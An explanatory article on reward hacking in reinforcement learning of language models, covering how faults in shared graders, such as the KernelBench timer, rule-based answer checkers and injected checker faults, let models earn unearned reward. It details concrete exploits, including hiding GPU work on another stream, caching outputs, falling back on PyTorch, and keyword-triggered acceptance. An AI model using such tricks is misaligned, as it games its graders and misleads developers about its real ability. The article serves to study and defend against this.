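# Reward hacks that spread through shared graders and recurring prompt styles

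## What reinforcement learning environments share, and why that can hide a reward hack

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by letting it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts and making higher-scoring behaviour more likely. An environment is a set of tasks with their prompts, tools and scoring, grouped under one label in the training logs, such as "competition maths" or "software repair". The grader is the program, test suite or language model that scores each response. Graders have faults, and models find some of them during training. A reward hack is behaviour that earns reward from the grader without doing what the task's designers intended, such as writing a program that passes its tests without solving the problem.

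Developers usually track reward separately for each environment, so a hack confined to one environment tends to show up as a reward curve that climbs too fast. But developers usually reuse some parts across environments, which may include the code that reads an answer, the judge or the style of prompt. A model that learns to exploit a shared part collects reward in every environment that uses it, and each environment's curve may look normal.

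### From a reward to a change in the model

This section concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program or judge checks each response against a reference answer or a test. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the name to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and the method's popularity to the model DeepSeek-R1.

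A training step starts with a prompt, such as a geometry problem. The model writes several complete responses, or rollouts. The grader gives each rollout a reward, normally 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make rollouts that scored above the average for that prompt more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

The comparison with the group comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced an algorithm named Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). An older method, PPO, needed a second network about as large as the model itself to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average reward of the attempts at the same prompt. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

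$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and the size sets how hard the update pushes. If all the rollouts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches the model nothing. (Implementations often add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

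With a pass-or-fail grader, the formula is simpler. Mroueh (2025) showed in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that if a fraction $p$ of the rollouts pass, each passing rollout has advantage $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each failing one has $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. If eight of 16 rollouts pass, the advantages are +1 and −1. If only one passes, its advantage is about +3.9 and each failing rollout's is about −0.26. The update therefore pushes hardest toward a passing response when passes are rare, as they are on a problem that the model cannot yet solve. If the only passing rollout used a trick, the update reinforces the trick with that +3.9 advantage.

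The formula depends only on the grader's verdict, not on whether the response is correct. Mroueh also proved that, for an idealised GRPO with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, repeated updates settle at a higher acceptance rate than the starting model's, provided that the starting rate was above zero. The proof requires only that the reward be 0 or 1. Gupta and Joshi point out that GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including wrong responses (false positives).

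This does not establish that a hack will displace honest responses. Mroueh's idealised solution multiplies the probability of every accepted response to a prompt by the same factor, so a hack would keep its initial share of accepted responses. Training a real model probably favours the hack, because the model uses one set of weights for all prompts. A trick that works on thousands of prompts is reinforced by each of them, while an honest solution to one problem mostly helps with similar problems. The more widely environments share a fault, the more often training reinforces the hack that exploits it.

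### Many environments, fewer graders

Large runs now mix many environments. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's technical report on an open model, describes a training stage with 21 environments and 37 datasets, covering maths, code, safety, chat and more. Each step used 256 prompts with 16 responses to each. NVIDIA found that training on all the environments together gave stable gains, whereas training on a single environment caused severe regressions on other benchmarks. For the later model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA again put all available environments into one stage, but noted that as the number of environments grows, each domain contributes only a few samples to each batch.

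Software for building environments makes it easy for them to share code. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes environments as installable packages, each with a dataset, a procedure for producing rollouts, and a "rubric" that holds one or more reward functions. New environments inherit from base classes that handle prompt formatting and the basic loop of generating and scoring. When a run combines several environments, an ID on each task routes it to the right scoring code, but different IDs can still lead to much the same code. The maths environment in INTELLECT-3 has 21,200 problems and the science environment 29,300, and both rely on math-verify, a program that parses and compares mathematical answers, together with a language-model judge. In the maths environment, the judge looks only at answers that math-verify has rejected. It can therefore recover correct answers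 in unusual formats, but it can also add false positives, and it can't remove any that math-verify has accepted.

The catalogue of NeMo Gym, NVIDIA's collection of more than 100 environments, has a column for the verification method. It lists math-verify for four maths and physics environments and a language-model judge for about thirty entries. Those entries may use different judge models or prompts, so the catalogue shows where graders might be shared but not how much sharing there is. Sharing can also be deliberate. In the software-engineering stage of *Nemotron 3 Super*, the developers reused a single harness but varied the tools and prompts so that the model could handle the formats of several coding agents.

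A grader is made up of verifier components. A grader that checks final answers has an extractor, which finds the answer in the response; usually a normaliser, which tidies the answer's notation; and a comparison rule, which decides whether the answer equals the reference. A grader for code has a test harness, which runs the program, tests or times it, and reports the result. A judge consists of a model, a prompt with grading instructions, and code that reads the verdict. The invented table below lists five environments against four such components.

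| Environment | Answer extractor | Symbolic comparison | Judge prompt | Test harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | all tasks | all tasks | – | – |
| Physics problems | all tasks | most tasks | some tasks | – |
| Medical questions | some tasks | – | all tasks | – |
| Data analysis | some tasks | some tasks | – | most tasks |
| Programming contests | – | – | – | all tasks |

The two sets of labels group the tasks differently. A fault in the answer extractor would affect four of the five environments, but only some of the tasks in two of them, medical questions and data analysis. If a log records only the environment's name, averages for those two mix affected and unaffected tasks, and nothing in the log shows that they share the extractor with competition maths.

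Developers who repair environments at scale find the same kind of fault in more than one environment. During the training run in *Avalon-M1* (2026), the team merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories and also changed the development kit, sandbox platform and harness that the environments used. It sorted the problems by mechanism, which kept similar faults from different environments together. For instance, two public coding environments leaked their solutions through git, the system that stores a project's past versions. SWE-Gym exposed the real fix in the project's history, and the MiMo coding environment left reference solutions on a branch inside the sandbox.

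### Where grader errors come from

Gupta and Joshi place the errors at four points in the training loop:

- The reference. The answer key may be wrong or incomplete. The survey puts the share of wrong references in HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, at 11%.
- Extraction and configuration. The grader may pull the wrong text out of a response or run with unsuitable settings. The choice of extraction method alone can move scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, by up to 10 points.
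- The checker itself. A comparison rule, test suite or judge may return the wrong verdict on a response that reached it intact. When researchers expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold, measured pass rates fell by as much as 19 to 29%.
- Access. The model may be able to alter the grader or its surroundings, for example by overwriting the evaluation code.

A wrong reference answer mostly damages its own dataset, but extraction, checking and access depend on code, prompts and sandboxes, which environments tend to share.

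The harm a grading error does depends on whether the model can learn to cause it. Suppose a grader accepts wrong answers at a rate $\rho^+$ and rejects right ones at a rate $\rho^-$, whatever else the response contains. The expected reward of a right answer then exceeds that of a wrong one by $J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$. With both rates at 10%, right answers earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.1. Subtracting the group average removes the constant 0.1, so the model still learns in the right direction, from a signal about four-fifths as strong. Random errors like these can do little harm. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a maths benchmark when the rewards of 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study with 30% flipped.

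Systematic errors depend on some property of the response, such as a format or a keyword, which a model can learn to produce. If the model already produces it often enough for training to reinforce it, the false positive is exploitable. The survey finds that exploitable false positives can stall or wreck training even when they are rare at the start. An audit that reports only an error rate would miss this risk. A component that errs on one response in a hundred is far more dangerous than one that errs on ten if a particular phrase always triggers the error and works in every environment that uses the component.

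### Two ways past a per-environment chart

A stratum is a group of training prompts that share a property, and it is hidden when no logged label marks it. For example, prompts whose answers go through the same extractor form a hidden stratum if prompts are logged only by environment. Prompts written in the same style also form one if nobody recorded the style.

Dilution occurs when a hack affects only a small share of the prompts in each environment. Each environment's average reward then barely moves, even if reward on the affected prompts jumps.

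When a hack raises reward by a similar amount in every environment, no environment stands out, and the reward curves look like general learning.

Small samples make dilution harder to see. If the 256 prompts in a step of *Nemotron 3 Super* were spread evenly over its 21 environments, each environment would get about twelve. Suppose the pass rate of a prompt, meaning the share of its responses that the grader accepts, has a standard deviation of 35 percentage points across prompts, which is a guess but not an extreme one. The average over twelve prompts would then vary by about ten points from step to step by chance. Smoothing over many steps removes most of that noise but not the dilution, and the model's learning also moves the average over those steps.

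A hack that raises reward across all environments is hard to spot because healthy runs can show the same rise. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), performance on a wide variety of reasoning and agentic benchmarks climbs steadily through a single multi-environment run, as the developers intended. Benchmarks outside the training set give some protection, since a hack that depends on a training grader may not carry over to them. *LegoEnv* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model on 1,516 environments. Its evaluation pass rate rose from 37.6% to between 38.3% and 41.3% by step 40 and stayed in that range, while training reward kept rising. The developers attribute the later gains to the model fitting its training environments and report no hack, but a hack that worked across all the environments could produce the same two curves.

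### Hidden stratification in medical imaging

The idea of a hidden stratum comes from work on classifiers. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) used "hidden stratification" for data that contains unrecognised subsets on which a model may perform differently. For example, the label "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour, and good average performance across them can hide poor performance on one.

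Their most striking case concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. They took an existing model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays and measured its AUC, which is the chance that the model ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The overall AUC was 0.87, close to the published result. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, and these easier cases raised the overall AUC. Detection matters less for patients with a drain, because they are already being treated, whereas an untreated collapsed lung can kill.

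In a second experiment in the paper, which comes close to dilution, the researchers removed three quarters of the dolphin pictures from the training data of an image classifier that predicted only broad classes. Its accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, while its accuracy on marine mammals, the broad class that includes dolphins, fell by only 4 points.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to measure the problem. Schema completion means adding finer labels to the test data in advance. It produces clear numbers, but only for subsets that somebody thought of. Error auditing means having a person look for patterns in the model's mistakes. This is how the chest drains came to light, but an auditor can easily overlook a rare subset. Algorithmic measurement uses a program to search for subsets, usually by clustering the data. Without using labels for the drains, a simple clustering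 of the collapsed-lung images produced a high-error cluster in which 17% had drains and a low-error cluster in which 84% did. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, the same method barely separated the subset with degenerative joint disease, which made up 12% of one cluster and 8% of the other.

Models don't always perform worse on hidden subgroups. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial system that detects up to 124 findings on chest X-rays. It was no worse at detecting collapsed lungs in any subgroup they examined, including those defined by a drain, than in the test set as a whole. This may be because it was trained on many fine-grained findings.

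All three remedies have counterparts in a training run. Developers can log which components scored each rollout, read the rollouts that earned reward, or cluster the prompts. Later work on classifiers developed the clustering approach into automated slice discovery. In both settings, an average over a coarse label can hide a group that behaves differently.

The average hid a failure in the X-ray classifier, whereas in a training run with a reward hack it hides an unearned success. The chest drain example involves both, because the model probably owed part of its 0.94 to a tube that has no causal bearing on the diagnosis, and that success helped keep the overall figure high. Averages can also hide plain failures in training. Gupta and Joshi report that in runs where the model's own majority answer served as the answer key, models stopped solving 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only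 0.7% while average accuracy stayed flat or rose.

The reversal matters when searching for a hack. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues could compare the classifier's output with a radiologist's labels, so the failure was clear once they had separated the images. In RLVR, the score may be wrong. Splitting reward by stratum can show that one group of prompts is gaining faster than the rest, but the model may have learned something useful there. Distinguishing a hack from useful learning requires an oracle reward, which is a score from a more trusted check. A classifier also stays the same during testing, whereas a model in training produces more of whatever the grader has been accepting, so a hack too rare to notice early in a run can be common by the end.

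## A timing fault shared by 250 GPU programming tasks

A GPU runs small programs called kernels, each of which performs an operation such as multiplying two matrices. Writing fast kernels takes rare expertise, but timing them is easy, so several teams have used reinforcement learning to teach language models to write them. Many of these teams train or test on KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks at three levels. Level 1 has 100 single operations, level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, and level 3 has 50 complete neural networks. Each task includes a working version in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and the model must write a faster program that gives the same output. Although the operations vary widely, the same test harness checks and times the programs for every task.

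Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, trained a model on all 250 tasks to write faster code in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs. They first fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3, an open model, on working code from six language models and then on its own correct programs. Speed counted only in the third stage, which used GRPO. The reward was the speedup

$$r=\frac{t_{\text{reference}}}{t_{\text{generated}}}$$

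where the two times are those of the PyTorch version and the generated program. A program that halves the running time earns 2.

A speedup has no upper limit, unlike a pass-or-fail reward. Suppose that 15 of 16 rollouts have genuine speedups between 1 and 2, and one has a false speedup of 100. The false one gets an advantage of about +3.9, while the advantages for genuine speedups of 1 and 2 differ by only about 0.04. The update therefore pushes hard toward the trick and barely distinguishes between good and mediocre code with genuine speedups. In CUDA-L1, each training prompt also contained two earlier programs with their speedups, and the sampling favoured programs with high speedups, so one with a false speedup could come back as an example for the model to learn from.

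### How the timer missed the work

A GPU takes its work from queues called streams. Jobs in one stream run in order, while jobs in different streams can run at the same time. The program that submits the jobs doesn't wait for them to finish.

KernelBench's timer put a start marker in the GPU's main stream, ran the generated code, put an end marker in the same stream and then waited for the whole GPU to finish. It measured the time between the two markers. Some of the generated code opened another stream to do its calculation, so the main stream had almost nothing to do and reached the end marker almost immediately. A calculation that took 10 milliseconds might be recorded as taking 0.1 milliseconds. The output could still be correct, because the harness waited for the remaining work after it had recorded the end time.

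The team's web account, DeepReinforce's *CUDA-L1* (2025), reports that 82 of the 250 generated implementations (32.8%) exploited this fault, and it reports an apparent overall speedup of 18 times. Neither the paper nor the web account breaks down the 82 cases by level, but at least 32 must come from levels 1 and 2 because level 3 has only 50 tasks.

An earlier version of the paper gave the overall figure as 17.7, and the revised version gives much lower results on the same type of GPU:

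| Speedup over PyTorch on an A100 | Earlier version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17.7 | 3.12 |
| Median | 1.81 | 1.42 |
| 75th percentile | 7.08 | 2.25 |
| Maximum | 449 | 120 |

The mean speedup fell by 82% and the median by 22%. In the earlier version, the mean was 12.3 at level 1, 6.39 at level 2 and 50.8 at level 3. Multiplying each mean by the number of tasks at that level gives totals of about 1,230, 640 and 2,540. The revised total for all 250 tasks is only about 780, so the means at levels 1 and 3 must both have dropped. Other corrections may have contributed, so comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of the timer.

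### Why careful measurement did not help

The developers had taken unusual care over timing. They gave each test its own GPU, ran the reference and the generated program in random order, and measured each candidate for 30 minutes. They discarded results that varied too much and took the median of the rest. If a speedup exceeded 3x, they repeated the test on another GPU of the same type and accepted the result only if the two measurements differed by less than 10%.

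These steps all reduce random error, but the timing fault was systematic, so a second GPU running the same timing code would reproduce a false speedup almost exactly. The earlier version also reported mean speedups between 13.9 and 19.0 on five other GPU models, which looked like strong confirmation. In the revised version, the means on the A100 and four of those models range from 2.38 to 3.85.

The earlier version already described two other reward hacks, and the training prompt forbade both, but it did not mention streams. On the *CUDA-L1* discussion page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and papers, a user reported that an outside group had tested the code and found that its timings were not properly synchronised across streams. The user picked five problems at random, corrected the measurements, removed speedups that came from standard PyTorch features, and found gains below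 1.5 times. The team replied that it had fixed the synchronisation.

KernelBench would normally count as one environment, so this fault is shared across tasks rather than across environments. The environment's average showed the effect of the hack, but the developers published that average as their main result. Checking individual tasks would not have made the problem obvious either, because 242 of the 250 appeared to run faster than the reference.

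### Faults in the harness and faults in a task

Li and colleagues also found cached results and changed task parameters.

A program that caches results stores each output with the memory address of its input. When a later input arrives at the same address, the program returns the old output without calculating anything. *SOL-ExecBench*, a kernel benchmark from NVIDIA (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), describes lazy evaluation, another way to avoid work during timing. The program returns an object that looks like a finished output but postpones the calculation until the harness compares it with the reference. Both hacks exploit faults in a shared harness and don't depend on the operation that the task asks for. Caching depends on a timing loop that reuses addresses, and lazy evaluation depends on an output check that accepts unfinished objects.

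Hacks that change parameters depend more on the task. Each KernelBench task has settings such as the batch size, the data dimensions and a scaling factor. The model learned to write code that reduced these values so that the program did less work. The harness should have enforced the settings, but which ones the model could usefully reduce, and by how much, varied by task.

The revised maximum of 120 comes from a fault confined to one task. The task runs a three-dimensional convolution, then replaces every positive value with zero and every negative value with zero, so the output is always zero. The model's program therefore returns a block of zeros prepared in advance. DeepReinforce presents this as a mathematical shortcut. The output is correct, but the program does none of the work the task was meant to measure. This one task contributes 0.48 to the mean of 3.12.

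KernelBench's developers have since repaired faults in both the shared timer and individual tasks. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists work timed on the wrong stream among common hacks and separately describes repairs to individual tasks. Some of those tasks contained operations that cancelled out, and dozens ran so briefly that the time needed to launch a kernel dominated the measurement. The evaluation group METR had removed 43 tasks with its own quality filters. Removing such tasks eliminates their individual faults, but removing the 82 tasks on which the model exploited the timer would have left the other 168 exposed to the same timing fault.

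### Repairing the timer or catching the code that exploits it

DeepReinforce found that prompt instructions were not enough to stop the timing hack. Its repair makes the main stream wait for every additional stream before the end marker. This corrects the component for all 250 tasks and still lets legitimate programs use several streams. It relies on the harness finding every stream the program creates.

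Output checks can also repair a component. Lin and colleagues require every output to be an ordinary, fully calculated PyTorch tensor (an array of numbers), which stops lazy evaluation in every task. They also copy the inputs and shift their memory addresses on every run to counter caching.

DeepReinforce's other defences catch individual hacks but don't fix the faults that allow them. It used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to inspect generated code, and reports a detection accuracy of just over 60%. It also built a database of more than 500 known hacks and showed the model similar past cases, which improved accuracy by 25%. Suspiciously large speedups, such as more than tenfold on a simple operation, triggered further checks of the output, memory use and GPU activity. These measures can reveal unnoticed faults, but any hack they miss still earns reward.

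Clipping rewards limits the damage, but it doesn't correct the timer or identify hacks. DeepReinforce subtracted a running average from each reward, divided by a running standard deviation and clipped the result to between -1.5 and 1.5. A false speedup of 100 can no longer outweigh all the other rewards, but it still receives the highest reward available.

Comparing a kernel's measured time with the limits of the hardware catches some hacks, even when nobody knows how they work. The Stanford developers calculate that an H100 GPU needs at least 0.138 milliseconds to multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in a common 16-bit format, so a shorter time means something is wrong. The check misses false speedups that stay within the physical limit, and many kernels start out slow enough to leave plenty of room for them.

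Programs can still hide work from the timer. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) demonstrates one that defeats timing checks around a single kernel by starting its calculation on another stream and returning immediately. The benchmark times a whole AI workload from a separate process, so the measured time includes work on any stream or thread, and the generated kernel can't reach the timer. *CANN Bench* (2026) guards against hidden work, cached outputs and altered timers on Ascend chips, which use different software from NVIDIA's. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues found in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* that timer manipulation and physically impossible scores could get past the verifier in live programming competitions.

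### What a count by exploit type reveals

Lin and colleagues ran AI agents on 235 kernel problems drawn from 124 AI models. Their harness and a language-model judge rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total, for reward hacking:

| Exploit | Rejected submissions | Share of all submissions | Component at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating at lower precision than required | 259 | 6.4% | Output comparison |
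| Altering the timing functions | 134 | 3.3% | Timer |
| Hiding work on another stream | 100 | 2.5% | Timer |
| Reusing a cached output | 67 | 1.6% | Timing loop |
| Three rarer types | 29 | 0.7% | Timer or output check |

The last column is an interpretation of the exploits that Lin and colleagues describe, and the last row follows from the total.

The percentages imply about 4,060 submissions, or 17 per problem, with an average of two or three rejected per problem. The 100 submissions with hidden streams covered at most 100 problems, so at least 135 problems had none. In a count by problem, a hidden stream would be one bad submission among 17, alongside others that failed for unrelated reasons. The count by type shows that 100 submissions exploited the same weakness.

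Grouping the types by component is more useful for deciding which part of the harness to repair first than the families Lin and colleagues use. Altered timing functions and hidden streams both target the timer, and together they account for 234 rejections, or 40%. Lin and colleagues put them in different families because the first changes the evaluation environment and the second runs work concurrently. They put lower precision in the same family as altered timing functions, although its remedy is a stricter comparison of outputs.

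The 2.5% for hidden streams does not show an improvement on the 32.8% in CUDA-L1, because the two figures were counted differently. Li and colleagues counted one implementation per task after training had rewarded speed under a faulty timer. Lin and colleagues counted every submission from agents working outside a training run, against a harness with defences. Lin and colleagues' counts also depend on their rules and on what they could detect. They ban additional streams outright, which may reject some honest programs. Some agents hid compiled machine code inside text strings, where a judge reading the source could not inspect it.

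### The same weakness in other training runs

Besides sharing a timer, kernel tasks all need a check that the model has written its own kernel instead of calling the PyTorch version.

In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained models on 180 KernelBench tasks and gave each correct program a reward of 0.3 plus its speedup. A program that only called PyTorch ran at the reference speed and earned 1.3, while a failed attempt at a real kernel earned nothing. In early runs, a 7-billion-parameter model often copied the PyTorch code, inherited it from the reference program or wrote a broken kernel that fell back on it. Baronio and colleagues attributed this to GRPO's strong push toward rare successes, since a model that can't write correct kernels is likely to succeed only by hacking. Switching to a stronger model, QwQ-32B, reduced the problem but did not end it. On level 2 tasks,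 QwQ-32B rewrote the operations that needed little compute and left the more demanding ones to PyTorch. The developers then gave zero reward to any program containing certain PyTorch functions or the code patterns used in the other hacks.

KernelBench's output check also had a fault. The harness ran the reference program first, and the generated program could then receive the same block of memory for its output, with the correct answer still in it. A generated program that calculated only part of the result could therefore pass. Running the generated program first removed the fault for every task, without any need to identify the programs that exploited it.

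*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) describes six hacks that evade the requirement for a useful custom kernel. The model might define a kernel and never call it, place it in a branch that never runs, discard its result, or use it only to copy a finished output or add zeros. It might also just call the standard operation. The grader follows the names in the code from its entry point and gives zero reward if it can't reach a custom kernel. This catches a kernel that the code never mentions again, but not one that adds zeros or sits in a branch that never runs. For those cases the developers use GPT-5 as a judge, with an "unknown" category for new hacks. The paper gives no counts by type, so it isn't clear how many cases are left to the judge.

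These hacks still appear in newer work. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) reports hacking in about 10% of the level 1 programs from an earlier kernel-writing model. *MusaCoder* (2026) trains a model for GPUs made by Moore Threads, a Chinese company. The verifier used in training records cheating or falling back on standard operations separately from compilation errors and wrong answers. Researchers can therefore track the overall rate of detected cheating during training, but to trace a rise to the timer, they would also need to log the kind of cheating detected.

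## Answer checkers that read and compare the final answer

The KernelBench timer served 250 tasks within one environment. Answer checkers are shared more widely, because a few programs score many maths and science datasets that have separate names in the training logs. A rule-based answer checker uses fixed rules, not a language model, to decide whether a model's response agrees with a reference answer.

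### From a response to a verdict

ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils* contains a typical checker from a reinforcement learning framework. It runs an extractor, then a normaliser, then a comparison rule.

The extractor searches the response for `\boxed{}`, the LaTeX typesetting command that draws a box around a final answer, and takes the contents of the last box. If there is no box, it takes the text after "the answer is". If that phrase is also missing, it takes the last number in the response.

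The normaliser removes line breaks, final full stops, dollar and percent signs, and units of measurement. It also turns number words into digits and rewrites different fraction commands in one form.

The comparison rule passes an answer that is identical to the reference, or a number that differs from a numerical reference by no more than 0.01%. It compares intervals and matrices element by element. For other expressions, it uses SymPy, an algebra library, to test whether the difference between the answer and the reference is zero. A boxed answer of "1,250 cm" matches a boxed reference of "1250" because normalisation removes the unit and the numerical comparison ignores the comma.

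A checker can fail when it extracts the final answer or when it compares that answer with the reference. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) gives examples of both from a public ranking of language models. The ranking's old checker expected every response to end with a set sentence, so it found no answer in a response that ended "Concluding he has \boxed{5} cars". It also made comparison errors, such as rejecting 0.333333 when the reference was 1/3.

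ModelScope's code, by contrast, has a normalisation error that can make it accept wrong answers. It treats single letters such as "m" (metres) and "h" (hours) as units and deletes them wherever they stand alone. The boxed answers m + 1 and h + 1 both become "+1", so the checker accepts one for the other.

Extraction can also damage the reference answer. ModelScope's code puts the reference through the same extractor as the response. Unless the dataset puts its references in boxes, the extractor reduces a reference stored as `\frac{1}{2}` to its last number, 2, and the checker then rejects one half and accepts 2. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar problem with Math-Verify, Hugging Face's checker. Parsing the reference directly could alter the expression, and the developers found it crucial to box it first.

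### Why many datasets share a checker

A checker needs only two pieces of text, so the same code can score any dataset with short final answers. *OlympiadBench* (2024), a benchmark of competition problems, uses one scoring pipeline for both mathematics and physics. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also note in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that good checking rules take time and expertise to write and still miss unusual cases.

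Developers tend to adopt or copy an existing checker. The Skywork team examined five and built its reward function around Math-Verify. ModelScope adapted its code from the evaluation script for Qwen2.5-Math, a family of maths models. Another team had already turned the Qwen checker into a reward function for reinforcement learning. Copies inherit the original's faults, and fixing one copy doesn't fix the others.

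A checker's settings can affect scores, as can its code. Gupta and Joshi report that extraction had a 10-point effect on MATH scores. When Hugging Face replaced its whole checker with Math-Verify and rescored 3,751 models, the models gained 4.66 points on average, or 61 problems out of 1,324. Scores for DeepSeek models almost tripled, because those models usually box their answers and the old extractor couldn't read boxed answers.

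### Measured error rates

Huang and colleagues tested three common checkers on responses from a strong open reasoning model, using GPT-4o to decide which responses were correct. GPT-4o agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. Precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct, was about 99% or higher on all four maths datasets. Recall, the share of correct responses that the checker accepts, was lower and fell on harder or more varied data:

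| Recall | MATH | Skywork-OR1 (harder maths) | WebInstruct-Verified (general science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| verl checker | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math checker | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

The wrong rejections included an angle of 45° where the reference was π/4. Recall also fell as the models being graded got stronger, partly because stronger models solved problems whose answers are harder to compare. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, looked at answers such as matrices and piecewise functions. They collected 168 cases where Math-Verify disagreed with OpenAI's o3, and human labels agreed with o3 in 94% of them.

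Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoided the need for a judge by starting from 4,990 reference answers and rewriting them in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Any rejection of a rewrite is then an error by the checker. Across 307,420 verdicts, Xin compared four configurations:

| Configuration | Equivalent rewrites accepted |
|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeekMath | 95.2% |
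| Cascade of string, numerical and SymPy comparisons | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX extraction | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression extraction only | 53.8% |

The two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures with the default settings. For example, Math-Verify accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop.

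The spread in the checkers' scores is more informative than their ranking. Xin did not count forms that a checker doesn't claim to handle. The string normaliser rejected every rewrite involving sets or unreduced fractions, and counting those would lower its score to about 87%. Models also don't produce these rewrites at the rates Xin tested, so the percentages don't measure how many rewards would be wrong in a training run.

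### Off-by-one answers from 10,000 upwards

The cascade in Xin's audit never rejected an equivalent rewrite. Its 12.7% shortfall came entirely from inputs on which it crashed or returned no verdict. A test that used only correct answers would therefore have revealed no wrong verdicts. Xin also tested wrong answers that differed from the reference by one. The other three configurations rejected all of them. The cascade rejected all 1,081 with a reference below 10,000 but accepted all 206 with a reference of 10,000 or more.

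The cause is the numerical comparison, which accepts an answer $a$ for a reference $b$ when, roughly,

$$|a-b|\le 10^{-4}\times|b|$$

This relative tolerance lets 0.333333 pass for 1/3, as it should. It allows an error of 0.05 for a reference of 500, which is harmless if the answer is a whole number. The allowed error grows to 1 at 10,000 and to 100 at 1,000,000, where the checker accepts 200 wrong whole numbers.

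Xin does not link the cascade to a named library, but the same tolerance is in ModelScope's code and in AReaL, a training framework from inclusionAI. AReaL's code includes a comment warning that the tolerance significantly affects results on GSM-Hard, a set of school maths problems with large numbers. Just below the warning is a stricter rule for whole numbers that would reject 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000, but it is commented out, so it never runs.

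The affected prompts all have large reference answers, but they are hard to pick out because a training log is unlikely to include a label for answer size. Large answers can occur in school arithmetic, combinatorics, physics and finance, so the affected prompts can be spread across many of the datasets that use the checker. A dataset with only small answers, such as the AIME competition (whole numbers from 0 to 999), is unaffected even if it uses the same checker.

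Xin's overall false-positive rate for off-by-one answers, 16.0%, is the share of tested references that were 10,000 or more. On a dataset where 3% of references are that large, the same checker would have a rate of 3%. Any effect on the reward curve would shrink in the same proportion. If a model learned to exploit the tolerance and its pass rate on that 3% rose from 40% to 70%, the dataset's average pass rate would rise by less than one point.

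A model could exploit the checker's 0.01% tolerance by rounding its answers. Rounding to five significant figures changes a number by at most 0.005%, so the checker would accept the rounded answer every time, and the model could skip the last digits of a long multiplication. The shortcut gains nothing for whole numbers below 10,000, which have at most four digits. Guessing a number within 0.01% of the answer is hardly easier than solving the problem. Xin ran no training, and neither the audit nor Gupta and Joshi's survey reports a model learning to round this way.

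The remedy must also allow for datasets that need a tolerance. *OlympiadBench* uses a default of $10^{-8}$, which would reject 0.333333 for 1/3, but allows a separate margin for each physics problem. Setting the margin for each problem is safer than applying one relative tolerance to all of them.

### Injecting faults into a correct checker

An audit of a checker can't show what a model will learn from the checker's faults. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding known faults to an otherwise correct checker. Random errors occur at the same rate throughout training, but systematic errors can become more or less frequent as the model learns to trigger or avoid them.

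The task was to add and subtract several decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The researchers trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for up to 500 steps. Each step used 64 new problems with four responses to each. They then measured accuracy on 500 further problems with the correct checker:

| Fault in the training checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
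|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common LaTeX marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the reference | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

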